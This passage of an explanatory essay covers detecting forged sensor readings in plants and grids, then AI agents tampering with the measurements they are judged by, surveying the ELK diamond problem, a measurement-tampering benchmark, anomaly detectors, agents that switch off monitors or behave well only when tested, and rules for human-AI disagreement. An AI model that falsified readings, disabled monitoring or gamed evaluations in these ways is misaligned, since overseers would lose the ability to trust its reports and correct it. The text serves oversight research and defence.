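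Liu and colleagues prove that someone who can alter more meters than there are spare equations can always change the readings without being detected by the consistency test. The four-stream plant has three spare equations, so access to four meters is enough. Fewer are enough where meters are badly placed. In the six-stream plant described earlier, meter 2 is the only meter on the recycle loop, so changing it alone disturbs no balance. Forged readings, like faults, are therefore harder to detect on loops with few meters.

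The forger also needs an accurate model. A grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre knows the current one. Any part of a false change that does not fit the balances shows up in full in the test statistic. A forger who raised meter 3 by a fifth and the others by a tenth would produce the same statistic, about 51, as the fault in meter 3 alone.

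This obstacle may be smaller than it seems. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites research by Albustami and Taha on water networks. In that research, forged readings that satisfied the hydraulic equations persisted for long periods and required only local knowledge of the targeted sensors.

People may notice forged readings that the tests miss. A 10% rise in every flow looks like higher production, but an operator who knows that nobody ordered more feed would want to know why. Still, none of these limits helps much against someone who already controls the meters and has the model, which could include an AI system that runs the plant.

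### How many corrupt sensors a plant can correct

If a forger can reach only some of the sensors, the rest may be enough to recover the truth. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the exact condition for linear systems without measurement noise. It assumes that at most q sensors are corrupt, the operator doesn't know which ones, and the false readings can be any size. The operator can always recover the system's state if and only if the sensors left after removing any 2q would still determine it.

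q is doubled because the operator has to rule out rival explanations. Suppose four sensors measure the level in one tank and a forger controls two of them. Sensors 1 and 2 show 0.50 m, while sensors 3 and 4 show 0.56 m. The level may be 0.50 m with sensors 3 and 4 corrupt, or 0.56 m with sensors 1 and 2 corrupt. The condition fails because 2q is four, and removing four sensors leaves none. With a fifth sensor the condition holds, and the value that three sensors share is correct.

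Noticing a forgery takes fewer sensors, because a single uncorrupted one is enough to reveal a disagreement.

| Corrupt sensors on one tank | Sensors needed to notice | Sensors needed to recover the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

No system can correct corruption in half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can correct any number below half, given enough readings over time, but real plants can easily be exceptions because each sensor measures only one part. If two sensors measure tank A and three measure an unconnected tank B, the operator cannot correct even one corrupt sensor on tank A, because no other sensor can show which of the tank's two readings is right. The result does not help with the street counters in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, which do not determine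 every pedestrian flow even when all of them work.

The best possible method looks for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that could explain the readings. This search is impractical for large systems, so Fawzi and colleagues also analyse a faster method that minimises the total discrepancy between the readings and the estimate. For a single tank level, the faster method gives the median reading.

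Random faults are usually easier to handle than coordinated forgeries. Suppose three of five level sensors fail by accident and show 0.00, 0.43 and 0.72 m, while the two good ones show 0.50 m. The two that agree are very probably right, because independent faults rarely produce the same wrong value. A forger controlling those three sensors would make their false readings agree, so the majority would be wrong.

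Failure rates are also a poor guide to the risk of forgery. Sensors that almost never fail together by accident may still share a password, and an intruder who finds it can alter all their readings.

### Protecting a few measurements

An operator may not need to protect every meter. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) proves that protecting a set of meters rules out undetected forgery of a quantity if and only if the operator could calculate that quantity from those meters alone. Operators can protect meters with guards, video monitoring or tamper-proof communication.

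Protecting a whole grid this way requires securing as many meters as the grid has unknown state variables, which can be several hundred. Bi and Zhang therefore look for the fewest meters that would protect the most important quantities, and leave the other quantities for later. If an operator chooses meters badly, a forger may still be able to alter many quantities even after many meters are secured.

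The four-stream plant has only one unknown, the overall flow, so protecting any one meter satisfies the theorem. But the theorem doesn't account for random error. If the operator protects meter 1 and a forger raises the other three by a tenth, the global statistic falls from 8.455 to 7.30, below the limit of 7.815. Meter 1's standard deviation is about a tenth of the flow it measures, so it is too imprecise to expose a change of that size. If the operator protected meter 2 instead, the statistic would be 56, as calculated earlier.

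Protecting a meter from tampering does not prevent ordinary faults such as drift. If a protected meter drifts, an engineer who trusts it unconditionally will blame the accurate meters that disagree with it.

### Signing readings at the source

A digital signature shows that a particular device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reading is true. A transmitter contaminated with sand, or one whose software an intruder had changed, would still sign a wrong level.

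Authentication also does not stop people who have valid credentials. Satchidanandan and Kumar give the example of Maroochy Shire in Australia, where a former employee issued false commands to the sewage system. According to Fawzi and colleagues, the January 2000 attack sent a million litres of sewage into a river, a park and the grounds of a hotel.

Many plants still send readings over industrial protocols that lack basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for more than twenty years. MeriTalk reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on the problem in February 2026. A plant can keep its old equipment and add a gateway that authenticates the traffic, but this does not protect messages outside the gateway's coverage, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. An overseer should therefore find out where a reading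 is signed, since an intruder between the sensor and that point can still change it.

### Satellite navigation

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or data link a false signal from outside. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* reports that a growing number of navigation users, including some in civil aviation, experience position errors of hundreds of kilometres every day, often without realising it. These errors are particularly common around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

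A receiver with six satellites in view can usually identify one false signal by comparing it with the others, but it cannot detect a full set of false signals that agree on a wrong position. Similarly, the balances cannot detect a tenth added to every flow reading.

In July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites officially began signing their navigation data. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, a page from the EU's space agency, EUSPA, explains that the signatures cover the orbit and timing data and make the signals harder to predict and replay. A receiver can use them to reject invented data. However, a delayed copy of a genuine signal still carries a genuine signature, and a receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from each satellite. A delay of one microsecond adds 300 metres to the apparent distance.

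The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits standalone use of the service to purposes that do not affect human safety. EUSPA's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* announces plans to cover more of Galileo's data and to authenticate GPS navigation data.

A vehicle can also check its position against sensors that do not use satellites. If the satellite position moves 500 metres in a minute while the wheel sensors record 200, at least one of them is wrong.

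### Adding a secret signal

A recording cannot respond to anything that happens after it ends, and engineers use this fact in a test called dynamic watermarking. The controller adds small, secret random movements to a valve's normal ones. The level in the tank should respond, so a reported level that does not is false.

Satchidanandan and Kumar analyse a process that follows the equation

x[t+1] = a x[t] + b u[t] + w[t+1]

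Here x is the true value, u is the control action, w is random disturbance, and a and b are known numbers. The control action is the normal response to the reported readings, which a forger may know, plus the secret movement. For each new reading, the operator subtracts the value predicted from the previous reading and the normal control action. The operator then averages the squares of the remainders twice, once after also subtracting the effect of the secret movements and once without.

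Suppose random disturbances change the level with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, and the secret movements change it with a standard deviation of 0.4 cm. For genuine readings, the two averages should be 0.3² = 0.09 and 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. A forger who knows everything except the secret movements could simulate a realistic level, but would get different averages.

| Source of the reported level | Secret movements subtracted | Secret movements left in |
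|---|---|---|
| Working sensor | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Simulation with normal scatter | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Simulation with extra scatter | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Adding scatter corrects the last column but makes the other column worse. Without the secret movements, both averages would only have to be 0.09, and the simulation with normal scatter would pass.

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that a corrupt sensor can pass both checks in the long run only if the average square of the distortion it adds is zero. This holds even if every sensor in the plant is corrupt and their distortions are coordinated. The proof assumes that the valve follows its instructions, that the linear model is accurate and that the disturbances are normally distributed. The result concerns a long-run average, so it does not rule out a brief false reading.

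The proof also concerns false changes in the level, which can differ from a false level. The two are equivalent in a process that returns to normal by itself, where a is between −1 and 1. In a simple tank, a is 1 because extra oil stays until someone removes it. A forger could shift the reported level by 6 cm once and report every later change correctly, and the average distortion would still approach zero. The operator might catch the shift when it happened, but not afterwards.

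*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) notes that the method is designed only to detect an attack. The method does not distinguish forged readings from those of a faulty sensor, since a stuck sensor's readings would not respond to the valve either.

The secret movements also disturb the process. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the method to nonlinear systems and gives a way to assess how much it reduces control performance. In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) trained a learning system to keep the movements small in normal operation and strengthen them when a replay seems likely. They tested it on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mechanical system and a physical motor. The system detected replays faster and with less loss of control performance than the methods they compared it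 with. It needs data from normal operation and separate tuning for each process.

This defence works only if the operator can influence the thing being measured. An operator cannot, for example, add a secret signal to the number of people walking past a street counter. The defence is more promising for cars, which can vary their own movements. *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) uses the test to match radio messages to the cars in view that sent them. In principle, a message from a car that did not exist would fail the test, because nothing in view would move as the message reported.

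### What a person on site can add

A dipstick reading does not pass through the plant's network, so an intruder there cannot alter it. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* also considers independent checks of selected quantities, as well as protected meters. A single independent check can reveal a forgery that no test on the existing data could detect. In the four-stream plant, a technician could clamp a portable meter with a standard deviation of 2% onto any of the pipes. The reconciled flow would be 10% too high, a gap of more than four standard deviations.

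An inspection shows only what is true at the time. A forger could send genuine readings while the technician is there and resume the forgery afterwards, so unannounced visits are better than scheduled ones. The technician can also misread the instrument, and should repeat a surprising reading before anyone acts on it.

A person's reading is a more or less useful check depending on where it comes from. In Wen's equation, d = s + c − h − b, the cyberattack c affects only the machine's reading, because the operator looks at a tube gauge on the vessel. If the operator reads the level from a control-room screen instead, c may affect both readings and cancel out. The human and the machine will then agree however large the forgery is, as happened to the Iranian officials during the Stuxnet attack.

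Counting instruments can make forged readings more convincing. Suppose five sensors on a compromised network show 0.56 m and an operator at the tube gauge reads 0.50 m. A majority vote would favor the sensors five to one, but an intruder could change all five with one break-in. An overseer who suspects forgery should instead count how many separate places an intruder would have to reach. By that count, the two readings are tied at one each. The 6 cm gap is reason enough to send someone to the tank with a dipstick, even if the operator's readings have a standard deviation of 2 cm.

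An overseer who has only a screen can still look for crude forgeries by checking for exact repeats. Stuxnet's looped readings repeated every 21 seconds, whereas real readings with random scatter almost never repeat exactly for long. A more careful forgery would pass this check, so someone should also occasionally read a gauge by eye and compare it with the screen.

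## When the AI can alter the measurements it is judged by

In the forgeries described so far, an intruder sent false data to the overseer and often to the control system. An AI agent that runs a plant may be able to change the readings itself. Suppose a company judges an agent by whether it keeps the oil in a tank at 0.50 m, and also lets it adjust the transmitter's calibration. If the oil rises to 0.56 m, the agent can drain 6 cm of oil or subtract 6 cm from the reading. The subtraction would be measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates measurements to appear to have achieved an outcome that it has not.

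After the subtraction, the transmitter shows 0.50 m, the agent reports 0.50 m and an overseer at the screen reads 0.50 m. Nobody disagrees, so nothing prompts the overseer to investigate. The agent's report is also no evidence that the reading is correct, because the agent controls the reading.

Suppose the agent misses its target on 10% of days, and three sensors check the result. When it succeeds, all three show success 99% of the time. When it fails, ordinary faults make all three show success only one time in a thousand. If all three show success, the chance that the agent has failed is about one in 9,000 (0.1 × 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.99)). If the agent also tampers with all three sensors to make them show success on a fifth of the days when it fails, that chance rises to about one in 45. Adding more sensors hardly lowers it if the agent can alter those too.

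Secret valve movements can expose a replayed recording, but not if the agent operates the valve, because it would see the movements in its own commands. The overseer would have to use a separate valve.

A hazard analysis, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), examines a similar problem in a system where an AI flags bomb threats in monitored chats. The human supervisor sees samples of the chats alongside the AI's decisions and reasoning. In one hypothetical scenario, the AI alters a conversation so that its decision looks correct, and a supervisor who compared the decision with the altered conversation would find that they matched.

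*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) distinguishes measurement tampering from reward tampering. Some AI systems learn by repeating behaviour that earns a numerical reward. Reward tampering directly changes how that reward is calculated, while measurement tampering changes the sensors or data used in the calculation. For the tank agent, editing the scoring program would be reward tampering.

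### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, sensors and machinery. A model uses the camera feed and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce just as good a video as a plan that stops a thief. But to predict the video correctly, the model must have computed that the camera would no longer show the real room. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such information, which it has computed but not included in its output.

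The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the model's internal calculations. People can supply correct answers for simple cases, including clumsy tampering that they can see, and hope that the reporter will then answer honestly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the model's picture of the world into human terms. For example, if the model records what is at every position in space, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

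| Situation | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case, diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, tampering that people can see | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, tampering that nobody can see | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and people can't supply training answers for it. Human mistakes in the simpler cases also make training favour the human simulator. If people answer 1,000 training questions and get 10 wrong, the simulator matches all 1,000 answers and the direct translator matches only 990.

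Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them because a capable enough system might defeat them all. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical camera images, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, differing answers show only that the reporter responds to some difference between the worlds, which may not be whether the diamond is safe.

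### A benchmark for detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests a version of this problem experimentally. It introduces four datasets in which each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The detection techniques don't have access to the true answer during training. Each dataset has a trusted set, whose examples are simple enough that the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, where they may not.

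| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | After a "protector" and a "robber" run their code, is the diamond still in the list? | The contents' shine, hardness and printed description | Code built only from simple actions |
| Generated stories | Will an AI really earn its profit target? | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
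| Text properties | Does a text meet the last condition on a list? | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Texts with a separate set of conditions |
| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | Programs of up to four lines |

The difficult cases are fake positives, in which every measurement is positive but the true answer is no. In one diamond example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock. The protector's code has already altered the other two measurements, so they still report the right shine and the word "Diamond". In one of the stories, an AI plans to forge the bank's website, invent transactions and use synthetic voices to answer the auditor's calls.

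The text dataset is more artificial. If a text meets the last condition on a list, an editing model adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference. In a fake positive, the text doesn't meet that condition, but earlier conditions trigger similar edits, such as "hopeful and happy anticipation" and a reference to an action movie. In the programming dataset, for example, a program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

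Roger and colleagues created the mismatches in these experiments themselves, and no AI tampered with anything to earn a reward. In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" answer.

### The detection techniques

Most of the techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements, including the false ones. The model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and a simple classifier called a probe searches that list for a pattern. The techniques do not use the true answers for the untrusted set.

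Of the two simplest baselines, one trains the whole model on the trusted set alone, which works if the model happens to learn "the diamond is there" rather than "the sensors look good". The other trains the whole model on the measurements from both sets, which works if the model is more confident about real positives than fake ones. A third technique keeps the measurement-predicting model fixed and trains only a new probe on the trusted set.

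Probing for evidence of tampering trains a probe to separate two labelled groups of examples. It labels every trusted example as free of tampering, and labels an untrusted example as tampered with if its sensors contradict each other. It leaves out untrusted examples whose sensors all agree.

Dirtiness probing instead trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives. Both real and fake positives in the untrusted set may look unusual, but the hope is that the fakes look more unusual.

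Probing after concept erasure removes information about the measurements before training the probe. Let z be the list of numbers for one example. Let n be a direction of length 1 that points from the average untrusted example with a negative measurement to the average one with none. The technique replaces z with

z − (z · n) n

For instance, if z is (3, 1) and n is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). The two groups now have the same average, so a probe trained on the trusted set can't simply detect whether the measurements look good, and may find the true answer instead.

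Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict each measurement in every example, but does not train it to predict whether all measurements are positive on untrusted examples where they all are. The model would then be less likely to learn to connect signs of tampering with that combined prediction. This explanation is doubtful, because a simpler version without the separate training on those untrusted examples did about as well on the diamond dataset.

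### Results on the four datasets

Roger and colleagues evaluated each technique by its AUROC, which is how often a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. They also trained a probe on the true answers as a ceiling.

| Dataset | How well the model predicted a single measurement (AUROC) | Detecting fake positives |
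|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines; tampering probe 0.93, dirtiness probe 0.91, exclusion fine-tuning 0.89 |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | Tampering probe best, dirtiness probing and concept erasure somewhat worse, exclusion fine-tuning poor |
| Text properties | 0.84 | Tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
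| Function correctness | 0.77 | Simple baselines did better than the probes and exclusion fine-tuning |

The paper describes the diamond results as close to the ceiling in one place and not close in another. On the stories, some techniques trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones. On the programs, even the ceiling was low, which suggests the model had not represented correctness well enough for any probe to find it.

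The diamond results were similar for types of action the model had not seen in training and for code whose keywords had been swapped for random letters. The tampering probe also stayed accurate when the proportion of fake positives changed, which is useful because an overseer would not know that proportion.

But Roger and colleagues excluded from the diamond test any example in which someone had interfered with a sensor while the diamond was safe. A tampering detector should raise an alarm in that case, unlike a detector that only checks whether the diamond is missing. An overseer who learns that an agent altered a sensor still has to check whether the agent did its job.

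### How contradictory sensors can reveal consistent tampering

The untrusted diamond set has 20,000 training examples. In 3,000 of them the sensors contradict each other, and in another 2,000 all three sensors show the diamond as present when it is gone. The tampering probe learns from the first group and has to recognise cases like those in the second.

Incomplete tampering leaves evidence that can help detect complete tampering. Suppose a diamond has been stolen and an agent hacks one of two cameras to hide the theft. The overseer sees the diamond on one screen and an empty pedestal on the other. If the agent hacks both cameras, both screens show the diamond, but a model that predicts both videos may still represent the hacking in much the same way. A probe that finds this shared pattern in the first case can detect it in the second.

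The method depends on contradictions between measurements being good evidence of tampering. They are in the diamond dataset, where innocent actions can't produce them, and in the stories, where innocent actions rarely do. But a program that passes three tests and fails two is usually just faulty. A probe trained on such examples learns to recognise ordinary mistakes, which may explain its poor result on the programming dataset. The text dataset has the same problem because its measurements can differ by chance, although the probe still helped a little there.

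The probe can also learn the wrong pattern from good examples. In one version of the stories, Roger and colleagues added a passage stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering, and the probe stopped working. It had probably learned to detect whether the auditor would notice something, rather than whether someone was tampering, and the auditor notices nothing when the tampering succeeds. Training a whole new model on the same labels worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

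Some kinds of tampering may never produce contradictory readings. If every sensor sends its readings through one program, an agent that edits the program changes all of them or none. Training can also make examples of partial tampering scarce, because an agent rewarded for consistent good readings has little reason to produce mixed ones. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create such examples by hand, or that developers could train a copy of the agent to tamper in a safer test environment.

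### Later tests and criticisms

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the diamond and story tests. The tampering probe scored 0.985 on the diamond test and 0.961 on the story test, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the original paper. On the stories, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 14% to about 4%. They suspect that small differences in how the two teams trained the underlying model caused the gap, and warn against comparing the numbers directly.

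Their own method, ACE, does not need sensors that contradict each other. It trains two classifiers to fit the trusted examples while disagreeing confidently about some of the untrusted ones. Ideally, one learns "the sensors look good" and the other "the diamond is there". ACE came within 0.01 of the tampering probe on the diamond dataset and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories. It could be useful against an agent that never leaves a failed attempt behind. However, the user has to set a minimum rate of disagreement. The version they tested used 10%, roughly the share of fake positives in the data, which a real overseer would not know.

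In a related study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when one kind of name appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when another kind appeared. They then tested whether detectors trained only on normal behaviour could flag the faulty answers from unusual internal activity. The detectors did well on some tasks, particularly arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, average scores on the tasks without arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Using a larger variety of names made detection harder in most cases, so some of the success with fewer names probably came from recognising the names.

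Few researchers took up the tampering benchmark. One who had used it complained in a review that only two papers had cited it by then, and thought simpler datasets and a conference submission might have helped. The reviewer also questioned whether sensors for most important tasks can be reliable even without tampering. They can be for a power station, where an overseer can measure the electricity. Roger and colleagues concede that research is harder to measure, because people may not recognise good work until the whole problem is solved.

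The same reviewer found the boundaries of measurement tampering too vague. Roger and colleagues accept that it can overlap with reward tampering, depending on how precisely a developer defines the reward. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case*, a follow-up post by the benchmark's creators, admits that they have no definition precise enough to show whether a given dataset has the right structure.

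The benchmark is best seen as an early test of an idea. Its models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and none was trying to evade a detector, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the same probes would work on a current agent.

### Agents that behave differently when watched

Instead of changing a reading, an agent might weaken the monitoring. Suppose an overseer tells the tank agent to free up space on a computer, and the agent takes this as permission to switch off a safety monitor. If the agent then denies switching it off, asking again will not settle the question, whether the agent is hiding something or is mistaken. The overseer needs a record of changes to the monitoring, kept where the agent cannot edit it.

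An AI system can also behave well only when someone is testing it. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) collects thirty documented cases of this and compares them with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions both in the laboratory and on the road, and the paper proposes the same kind of comparison for AI. The tester varies the feature that the system may be using to recognise a test, and then varies unrelated features. A large change in behaviour only in the first case would suggest that the system switches its behaviour when it detects a test. The paper does not validate this as a detection method.

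The tank's overseer could try a simple version of this with a dipstick. If the transmitter matches the dipstick on announced visits but reads 4 cm lower on unannounced ones, an ordinary calibration error is unlikely. Something about the announcement must be changing the readings or the level, and the agent is an obvious suspect if it can see the visiting schedule.

Inspectors of nuclear weapons face a similar problem, because the country they inspect may have tampered with their radiation detectors. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) tests for tampering by sending many varied inputs to a system and comparing its responses with the expected ones. The method detected representative tampering attempts, particularly in the stream of gamma-ray data. It would detect tampering by an AI agent only if the agent could not recognise the test and restore the sensor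 first.

### Internal activity as a further witness

A model's internal activity may contain information that its report leaves out, so monitoring it can help to expose a false report. But this activity is not independent of the sensors the model relies on. If a stuck sensor gives the model the wrong level, a probe will find that the model internally represents that level as true, so overseers still need to check the level directly with a dipstick.

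The benchmark scores give a rough idea of how much such a monitor could add. Suppose the monitor's scores for real and fake successes follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.93, a threshold that catches 95% of the fakes also flags about a third of the real successes. With an AUROC of 0.985, such a threshold flags about 8% of them.

In the tank example, the chance that the agent had failed was one in 45 when all three sensors showed success. An alarm from the better monitor would raise this to about one in five, and silence would lower it to about one in 800. These changes are useful, but the figures hold only if the monitor works as well on the agent as it did on the benchmark. Even then, about four out of five alarms would be false, so an alarm should lead to a check of the tank before any verdict.

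Using the monitor in training could make it less reliable. If a developer lowers an agent's reward whenever the monitor detects tampering, training will favour both honest work and tampering that the monitor misses. In the discussion under *Measurement tampering detection as a special case*, one critic argues that the agent would have an incentive not to develop a clear internal distinction between tampering and acceptable behaviour. The post's defenders hope that a model represents tampering distinctly enough for a fixed technique to keep working. The benchmark cannot settle this, because nobody trained its models against a detector.

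There may also be no efficient test for tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the aim as distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which someone tampers with the cameras. Number theory has an example of two different causes producing the same result. Fermat's test for prime numbers raises a number a to the power n, divides by n and checks that the remainder is a. Every prime n passes for every smaller a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Better tests reject 561, but an overseer who had only Fermat's test could not rule it out by trying more values of a.

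The test results do not support using such monitors as the main defence. The tampering probe did worse than simple baselines on the programming dataset, and no detector in the study of "quirky" models worked everywhere. Johnston and colleagues think their methods may be useful for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. For now, an alarm from such a monitor is a reason to look more closely at a case, but overseers still have reason to check cases that raise no alarm.

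### When the AI is the first to notice a broken sensor

An agent that contradicts a sensor may be right. It may see hundreds of readings a second and notice drift long before a person would. An overseer who treated every such report as attempted tampering would lose one of the main benefits of having the agent.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) includes an invented case in which an outside contractor has forced a cargo ship's AI system to supply false performance data. When a designer asks whether the data are accurate, Llama-3.3-70B, playing that system, answers that they are not and calls for immediate action. The model's instructions described the manipulation, so the example shows that it was willing to disclose a problem but doesn't test whether it could find one.

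Finding a corrupted dataset seems to be harder. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested whether AI agents doing research would notice that someone had corrupted a dataset. The agents detected the problem in only about 7% of the runs in which they retrieved the dataset. No combination of agent and instructions exceeded 14%, and instructions that made the agents harder to mislead did not reliably improve detection. Some agents said the corrupted data had signs of trustworthiness that it lacked, and some questioned the methods behind the existing dataset instead.

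If an agent notices only 7% of corrupt datasets, its silence is weak evidence that a dataset is sound. When one dataset in ten is corrupt, hearing no complaint lowers the probability of corruption only from 10% to about 9.4%. Instrument readings may be easier to check than research data, so an overseer should measure the detection rate for the specific agent and sensors, for example by planting a few known faults.

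When the agent does dispute a reading, the overseer can consider whether the agent would benefit from being believed. Suppose the transmitter shows the target level of 0.50 m and the agent reports that the true level is 0.56 m. The agent is admitting that it missed its target, so it gains nothing obvious from a false report. If the transmitter instead shows 0.56 m and the agent blames a faulty sensor, its report would excuse a failure. The agent may still be right, but the overseer has more reason to check before accepting its explanation.

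In the second case, an honest repair and a forgery can be the same action. Subtracting 6 cm from the transmitter's reading corrects it if the oil is at 0.50 m and falsifies it if the oil is at 0.56 m. The logged command is the same either way. The agent should therefore be able to propose a new calibration but not apply it until someone has measured the level with a dipstick. The plant should also keep the unadjusted readings where the agent can't change them, so that an engineer can undo the correction if it is wrong.

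## Acting before the disagreement is settled

Checking the tank with a dipstick can settle the dispute over the transmitter, but oil keeps flowing in while someone fetches the dipstick. The overseer doesn't yet know which reading is right but has to decide whether to stop the inflow. That decision depends on how likely each reading is to be right and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Stopping for an alarm that is probably false

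Suppose a process is in danger on 1% of the occasions when a human and an AI check it. The AI reports 95% of real dangers and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe occasions. The human reports 80% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 2% of safe occasions. If their errors are independent and only the AI reports danger, there are two possible explanations:

The human has missed a real danger: 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.0019

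The AI has raised a false alarm: 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.0485

The probability of danger is 0.0019 / (0.0019 + 0.0485), or about 3.8%, so the human is right in about 96% of such disputes.

The overseer should still stop the process if a missed danger is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop. If a needless stop counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 3.8 units for continuing (0.038 × 100) and 0.96 for stopping. In general, if a missed danger is r times as harmful as a needless stop, stopping has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + r). When r is 100, that threshold is just under 1%.

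| Who reports danger | Share of all checks | Probability of danger | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9% | 88% | Stop |
| AI only | 5.0% | 3.8% | Stop |
| Human only | 1.9% | 2.1% | Stop |
| Neither | 92.2% | 0.01% | Continue |

When a missed danger is this much worse than a needless stop, the overseer should stop if either observer reports danger, without first deciding whom to believe. If a missed danger were only ten times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping would be about a 9% chance of danger, and the overseer should continue when only one observer reports it.

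The assumption of independent errors matters little here. At the given detection and false alarm rates, the probability of danger when only the AI reports it stays between 2.9% and 6.3%, however the errors are correlated. The prior probability of danger matters much more. If danger were present on only 0.1% of occasions, the probability of danger after an alarm from the AI alone would be 0.4%, and continuing would be the better choice.

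### When another measurement is worth the wait

When only the AI reports danger, a stop wastes 0.96 units on average. A perfect check would avoid that waste, so it is worth doing if it uses up to 0.96 units itself, provided that nothing can go wrong in the meantime. If the process keeps running during the check, a real danger may do its damage before the result arrives. If the chance of that is above about a quarter, stopping immediately is better than checking first, even if the check uses no units at all.

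An imperfect check can also be worthwhile. Suppose a third observer, whose errors are independent of the other two, detects 90% of dangers and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe occasions. If this observer reports no danger, the probability of danger falls from 3.8% to 0.4%, and the overseer can continue. Following the third observer reduces the average loss from 0.96 units to 0.47, so the check is worth about half as much as avoiding one needless stop.

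A less accurate check may not help. If the third observer detected only 70% of dangers and raised false alarms 30% of the time, a report of no danger would lower the probability of danger only to 1.7%. That is still above the threshold, so the overseer would stop regardless of the third observer's report. Before taking a measurement, an overseer should ask which result would change the decision.

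### Five default rules

Few operators can do this arithmetic during an alarm, so it makes sense to choose a rule in advance. The table compares several rules over 10,000 checks, 100 of them made when there is a real danger, using the same error rates.

| Rule | Dangers missed | Needless stops | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prevails | 20 | 198 | 2,198 |
| AI prevails | 5 | 495 | 995 |
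| Stop if either reports danger | 1 | 683 | 783 |
| Third party, right 90% of the time, settles each dispute | 3 | 77 | 407, plus 696 adjudications |
| Perfect measurement settles each dispute | 1 | 10 | 110, plus 696 measurements |

The last two rows assume that waiting is safe. The ranking also depends on the error rates and the costs, so a different rule could be best for another process.

Wen argues that AI should not have priority over people because it currently makes no value judgements. An operator may also know something that the AI does not, for example that a maintenance crew is working on the tank. But Wen concedes that an AI without priority cannot resist human sabotage. Giving people priority also offers no protection against their honest mistakes, which is why this rule is the most expensive in the table.

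Letting the AI prevail makes the most sense when the AI is clearly more accurate or when people cannot react in time. It fails when the AI responds correctly to bad sensor data, as the stall protection did on Lufthansa flight 1829.

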